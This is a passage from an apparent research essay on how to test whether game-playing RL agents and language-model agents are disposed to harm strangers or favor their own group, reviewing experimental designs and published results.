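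To count as evidence of a disposition, the pattern also has to be stable across instructions. In one part of *The AI in the Mirror*, language models played a 20-round public goods game after being told that their partner was either "another AI agent" or the model itself. The real partner was a different model in both cases. When both players were instructed to prioritize the common good, GPT-4o contributed an average of 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing itself. When both were instructed to maximize their own payoffs, it contributed 3.0 points more. With reworded instructions, the differences shrank to 0.5 less and 0.1 more. The partner's stated identity affected GPT-4o's contributions, but not in a consistent enough direction to count as a disposition to favor its own kind.

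### Does punishing unfamiliar conventions count?

One objection is that a policy that reliably punishes unfamiliar conventions is already disposed to harm strangers. If every stranger follows an unfamiliar convention, the policy will shoot every stranger, and the harm to them is the same whatever the reason.

The objection is right on the practical question of whether to place an agent among strangers, which should depend on how much harm the strangers suffer, whatever the cause. Such a policy does have a disposition, but it is to punish anyone who departs from its convention. It would shoot a training partner that crossed the boundary and spare a stranger that respected it.

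The cause of the harm matters because the remedies differ. If an agent harms newcomers for breaking the local convention, teaching them the convention or making the agent norm-adaptive (able to accept other reasonable norms) would protect them. Neither would protect them from an agent that shoots at them because their color is unfamiliar.

The distinction is less clear when the convention has no effect on anyone's reward. Suppose members of a population always turn twice before eating, and shoot anyone who doesn't. They are enforcing a rule, but its only effect is to separate the players who trained with them from those who didn't, so in practice it is a handshake. By the definition above, these agents are disposed to harm strangers.

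### What each explanation predicts

In the table below, learned recognition means treating players worse if they don't give a signal, such as a handshake, that the agent's own population uses. Group preference means treating players worse because a color or label marks them as members of another group.

| Test | Skill fitted to one partner | Clashing conventions | Learned recognition | Group preference |
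|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay a scene, changing only the partner's origin | Equal firing | Equal firing | More firing at strangers if the scene reveals the signal | More firing at strangers if their group is visible |
| Swap appearances | No change | No change | No change if the signal is a movement | Harm follows the appearance |
| Stranger imitates the familiar convention | Hit rates move closer | Gap disappears | Gap remains unless the stranger also copies the signal | Gap remains |
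| Remove the gain from harm | Gap shrinks | Gap remains only if strangers still break the rule | Gap shrinks if harm was a means to reward | Gap remains |
| Examine first strikes | Equally common against both | They follow a breach of the convention | They follow a missing signal | They can come before the stranger has acted |
| Allow time to adapt | Hit rates move closer | Gap shrinks once either side adapts | Gap remains until strangers learn the signal | Gap remains |
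| Use inactive targets | Equal harm | Equal harm | Equal harm, since neither target can signal | More harm to the outsider |

More than one explanation can be true of the same agent, so a test may remove only part of the gap.

### Replaying the same scene

The most direct test is to pause a game, copy it and change one thing. *CounterPlay* (2026) uses this method with driving agents trained by self-play. It restores the simulator and every agent's memory to a chosen moment, then runs a frozen policy from there several times, at settings from cautious to aggressive. All the copies use the same random draws, which reduces differences due to luck. They also run until the same deadline, so that the effects on other cars are comparable.

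To study aggression, a tester could replace a familiar partner with a stranger on the same square, facing the same way, but the agent would still remember playing with the familiar partner. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes the complementary test, which freezes the environment, replaces only the history the agent can see, and continues with the same policy. In a game where agents can fire a beam, the tester could give the agent a memory of playing with either a familiar partner or a stranger, then pair it with either one. If the agent fires more when it remembers a stranger, regardless of its current partner, it is reacting to what the stranger did earlier.

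The copies also have to behave like the original. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* calls for measuring how often a restored run agrees with the original when nothing has changed. If two unaltered copies choose different actions on 3 percent of steps, a 2 percent difference between partners is weak evidence that the partner affected the agent's actions.

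Comparing action probabilities is more sensitive than counting shots, because an agent may become much more likely to fire but still not fire during the test. McKee and colleagues compare how different policies act in the same states using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A tester could use it to compare one policy's responses to two partners. Suppose an agent either fires or walks on, and the probability that it fires is 0.10 when it meets a familiar partner and 0.25 when it meets a stranger. The distance is then (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. The distance would be the same if the probability of turning left, rather than firing, rose by 0.15, so the tester should also report the probability of firing.

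### Swapping appearances

If an agent responds to a color or label, exchanging the colors or labels should redirect its behavior. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran this test with groups of 9 to 25 language-model agents from up to five model families. In one of their games, the agents vote to remove each other until only a few are left. The researchers showed the agents everyone's true model family, shuffled family names, arbitrary colors or nothing. They then looked for blocs of agents that adopted each other's votes and scored how well the blocs matched each grouping, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. These are the scores for 12 agents from four equally large families:

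| What the agents saw | Match with the labels shown | Match with the real families |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 0.05 |
| True family names | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled colors | 0.75 | −0.01 |

The blocs followed the labels rather than family, even though messages from the same family were slightly more alike in style and agents might have recognized their own family by its writing. This is strong evidence that the label caused the split. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the score measures whose votes agents adopted, not whether they voted outsiders out more often, and because players lost nothing by being removed.

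Labels can also suggest that some players are more reliable than others. Soffer and colleagues found that describing the other participants as safety-aligned changed how readily models followed them overall, but models still followed insiders more and outsiders less.

Chen moved agents to another group, which changed their label, and then had them divide points between two strangers, one with the old group's label and one with the new group's. Agents on 14 of 15 OpenAI models favored the new label, so any favoritism toward the old one did not last.

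In the nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning, the boat-race experiment by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, learners kept choosing partners by color after color had stopped predicting how a partner rowed. A swap can't separate this statistical discrimination from a plain preference for one color. Further experience may help tell them apart, since a bias based on expectation should fade as contrary evidence builds up.

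### Having a stranger follow the familiar convention

In an imitation test, the tester teaches a stranger the convention of the agent's population, either with a script or by training it on recordings of a familiar partner. The stranger should copy the rule that the agent may be enforcing but keep its other habits. If it copied everything, including the partner's appearance, the gap in harm between strangers and partners would vanish for any agent, even one disposed to harm strangers.

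Here are two invented agents that share a field of apples with a partner. Each sometimes fires at a partner that crosses into its half. The figures are per 1,000 steps:

| | Familiar partner | Ordinary stranger | Stranger that imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X: partner's crossings | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Agent X: shots at partner | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Agent Y: partner's crossings | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Y: shots at partner | 2 | 12 | 9 |

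Both agents have a raw gap of 10 shots. Agent X fires after half of all crossings, no matter who crosses. When the stranger crosses as rarely as the familiar partner does, its gap falls to 0, so the clash over the boundary explains the whole gap.

Agent Y also fires after half of all crossings, which accounts for 5 of its 12 shots at the ordinary stranger. The other 7 shots don't follow a crossing. Imitation reduces the gap from 10 shots to 7, so the clash of conventions explains less than a third of the gap.

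To find the cause of the remaining 7 shots, the tester could swap the players' colors. If Agent Y now fires 2 shots at the imitating stranger and 9 at the familiar partner, it is responding to color. This response could still be an accident of how its network reacts to anything new. The tester should therefore repeat the test with several unfamiliar colors and with agents from several training runs. If agents from half the runs fire more at new colors and the rest fire less, the training method doesn't generally produce hostility to strangers, even though Agent Y is hostile.

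A gap can remain even if it isn't statistically significant. Chen supports claims of no effect with an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies within a range chosen as negligible, in this case one point either side of zero. If the plausible range for Agent X's remaining gap is −1 to 1 shots, the tester could reasonably say that imitation removed it, but with a range of −6 to 6 the data are too imprecise to support that conclusion.

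No published study appears to have run this test in a game with a beam. The closest results come from Knight and colleagues, whose handshake strategy accepted outsiders with similar opening moves, and from Chen, who nearly eliminated favoritism by scripting even splits.

### Removing the gain from harm

An agent that shoots strangers to get their apples should stop once there is nothing to take. But if the tester secretly makes apples worthless, an agent with a frozen policy will go on firing as before, because it can't observe the change. The tester has to make the change visible, for instance by emptying the field, or let the agent continue training with the new rewards.

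Removing the apples may also remove any reason to cross the boundary, which would end a clash of conventions too. The test is therefore better at revealing a group preference than at separating the other explanations. A harder test would take some reward from the shooter for every shot. A gap that persisted after further training couldn't then be a habit that survives only because shooting has no penalty.

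The way a choice is set up can also affect how agents treat outsiders. In Chen's experiments, when agents could only divide points between an insider and an outsider, 54 to 58 percent of splits in one set of runs gave one recipient everything. Deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" reduced the share to 25 percent, and letting agents keep points reduced it to zero. Grid-world agents might similarly fire at strangers more when firing carries no penalty and they have little else to do.

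Even if an agent accepts a loss to harm outsiders, that doesn't prove it prefers its own group. Lauffer and colleagues' agents gave up points to make outsiders lose more, but their training had rewarded them for outsiders' losses.

### First strikes and retaliation

The order of events can show whether an agent attacks strangers or responds to them. A log should record every shot and whether the target had already fired, crossed a boundary or broken some other rule. A difference in treatment can also appear before either player has a move to respond to. In the public goods game in *The AI in the Mirror*, three of the four models changed their first-round contributions by 2 to 3 points depending on whom they believed they were playing.

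Some apparent first strikes are misdirected retaliation. In Montrey and Shultz's simulation, individuals that couldn't tell outsiders apart retaliated against innocent outsiders after a different outsider had defected. The log should therefore distinguish strangers that have done harm from those that only resemble one that has.

Chen looked for this kind of spillover by adding a cheating scandal to the agents' histories. With 14 of 15 models, agents then gave the cheater nothing, but favoritism toward uninvolved members of the cheater's group changed by less than a point.

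In the same experiment, several of the models, including the GPT-4.1 family and o3, gave a cheater from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than an outsider who had cheated in the same way. That comes close to what a group preference predicts, since only the group differed. However, the agents had already played ten rounds in which most groups favored their own members, so they may have been copying that behavior.

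### Time to adapt and inactive targets

Harm caused by a clash of conventions should decline if the players can adapt to each other's conventions, as the norm-adaptive agents built by Stastny and colleagues did. Ordinary agents with frozen weights can adapt only as far as their memory allows, so if they keep harming strangers more than their training partners, it may just be because they can't learn the strangers' conventions.

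Past mistreatment can also have lasting effects. Chen had two members of an agent's own group target it for five rounds. After another 15 neutral rounds, GPT-5.6 Terra favored its group by only 2.3 points, compared with 9.3 points when the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded the offenders. A lasting difference in treatment can therefore come from how others behaved earlier, so a time-to-adapt test should begin with players that have no shared history.

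A tester could place two motionless players at equal distances from the agent, one that looks like a member of its population and one that looks like an outsider. Neither target can dodge, cross a boundary or shoot back, so if the agent shoots the outsider more, fitted skill and a clash of conventions are both unlikely explanations. An agent that relies on a handshake should treat both targets alike, because neither can respond. It might even attack a familiar partner that the tester has switched off. The idle bot that Agapiou and colleagues use in Territory Rooms could serve as the outsider.

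### What the main experiments leave open

None of the experiments in games with a beam changed only a partner's origin while recording attacks. This table lists what each main experiment leaves unresolved:

| Experiment | Explanations left open |
|---|---|
| Laser Tag (Lanctot and colleagues) | Fitted skill or a clash of conventions could explain the fewer hits on strangers |
| Tag with an unfamiliar runner (Qu and colleagues) | Fitted skill, a clash between chasers, or a runner that is harder to catch |
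| CleanUp-Lite (Morri and colleagues) | The partner's selfish play could explain the extra zaps, and it was not a stranger |
| Melting Pot scenarios (Agapiou and colleagues) | All four, because the bots differ in behavior as well as origin |
| HarvestPatch (McKee and colleagues) | All four, because the results show only apples collected |
| Asymmetric Coin Game (Stastny and colleagues) | A clash explains the mistaken punishment, but the researchers built in the punishing |
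| Driving among replayed humans (Cornelisse and colleagues) | Fitted skill or a clash, with no gain from collisions |
| Balance Beam (Sarkar and colleagues) | Recognition probably explains the sabotage that mixed-play removed, and a clash could explain the low scores that remained |
| Boat race (Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues) | Learners may have sought one color or avoided the other |
| Voting game (Del Giudice and colleagues) | Agents may have sided with insiders without targeting outsiders |
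| Point sharing (Chen) | Observed norms explain most of the favoritism, but agents could only withhold points |
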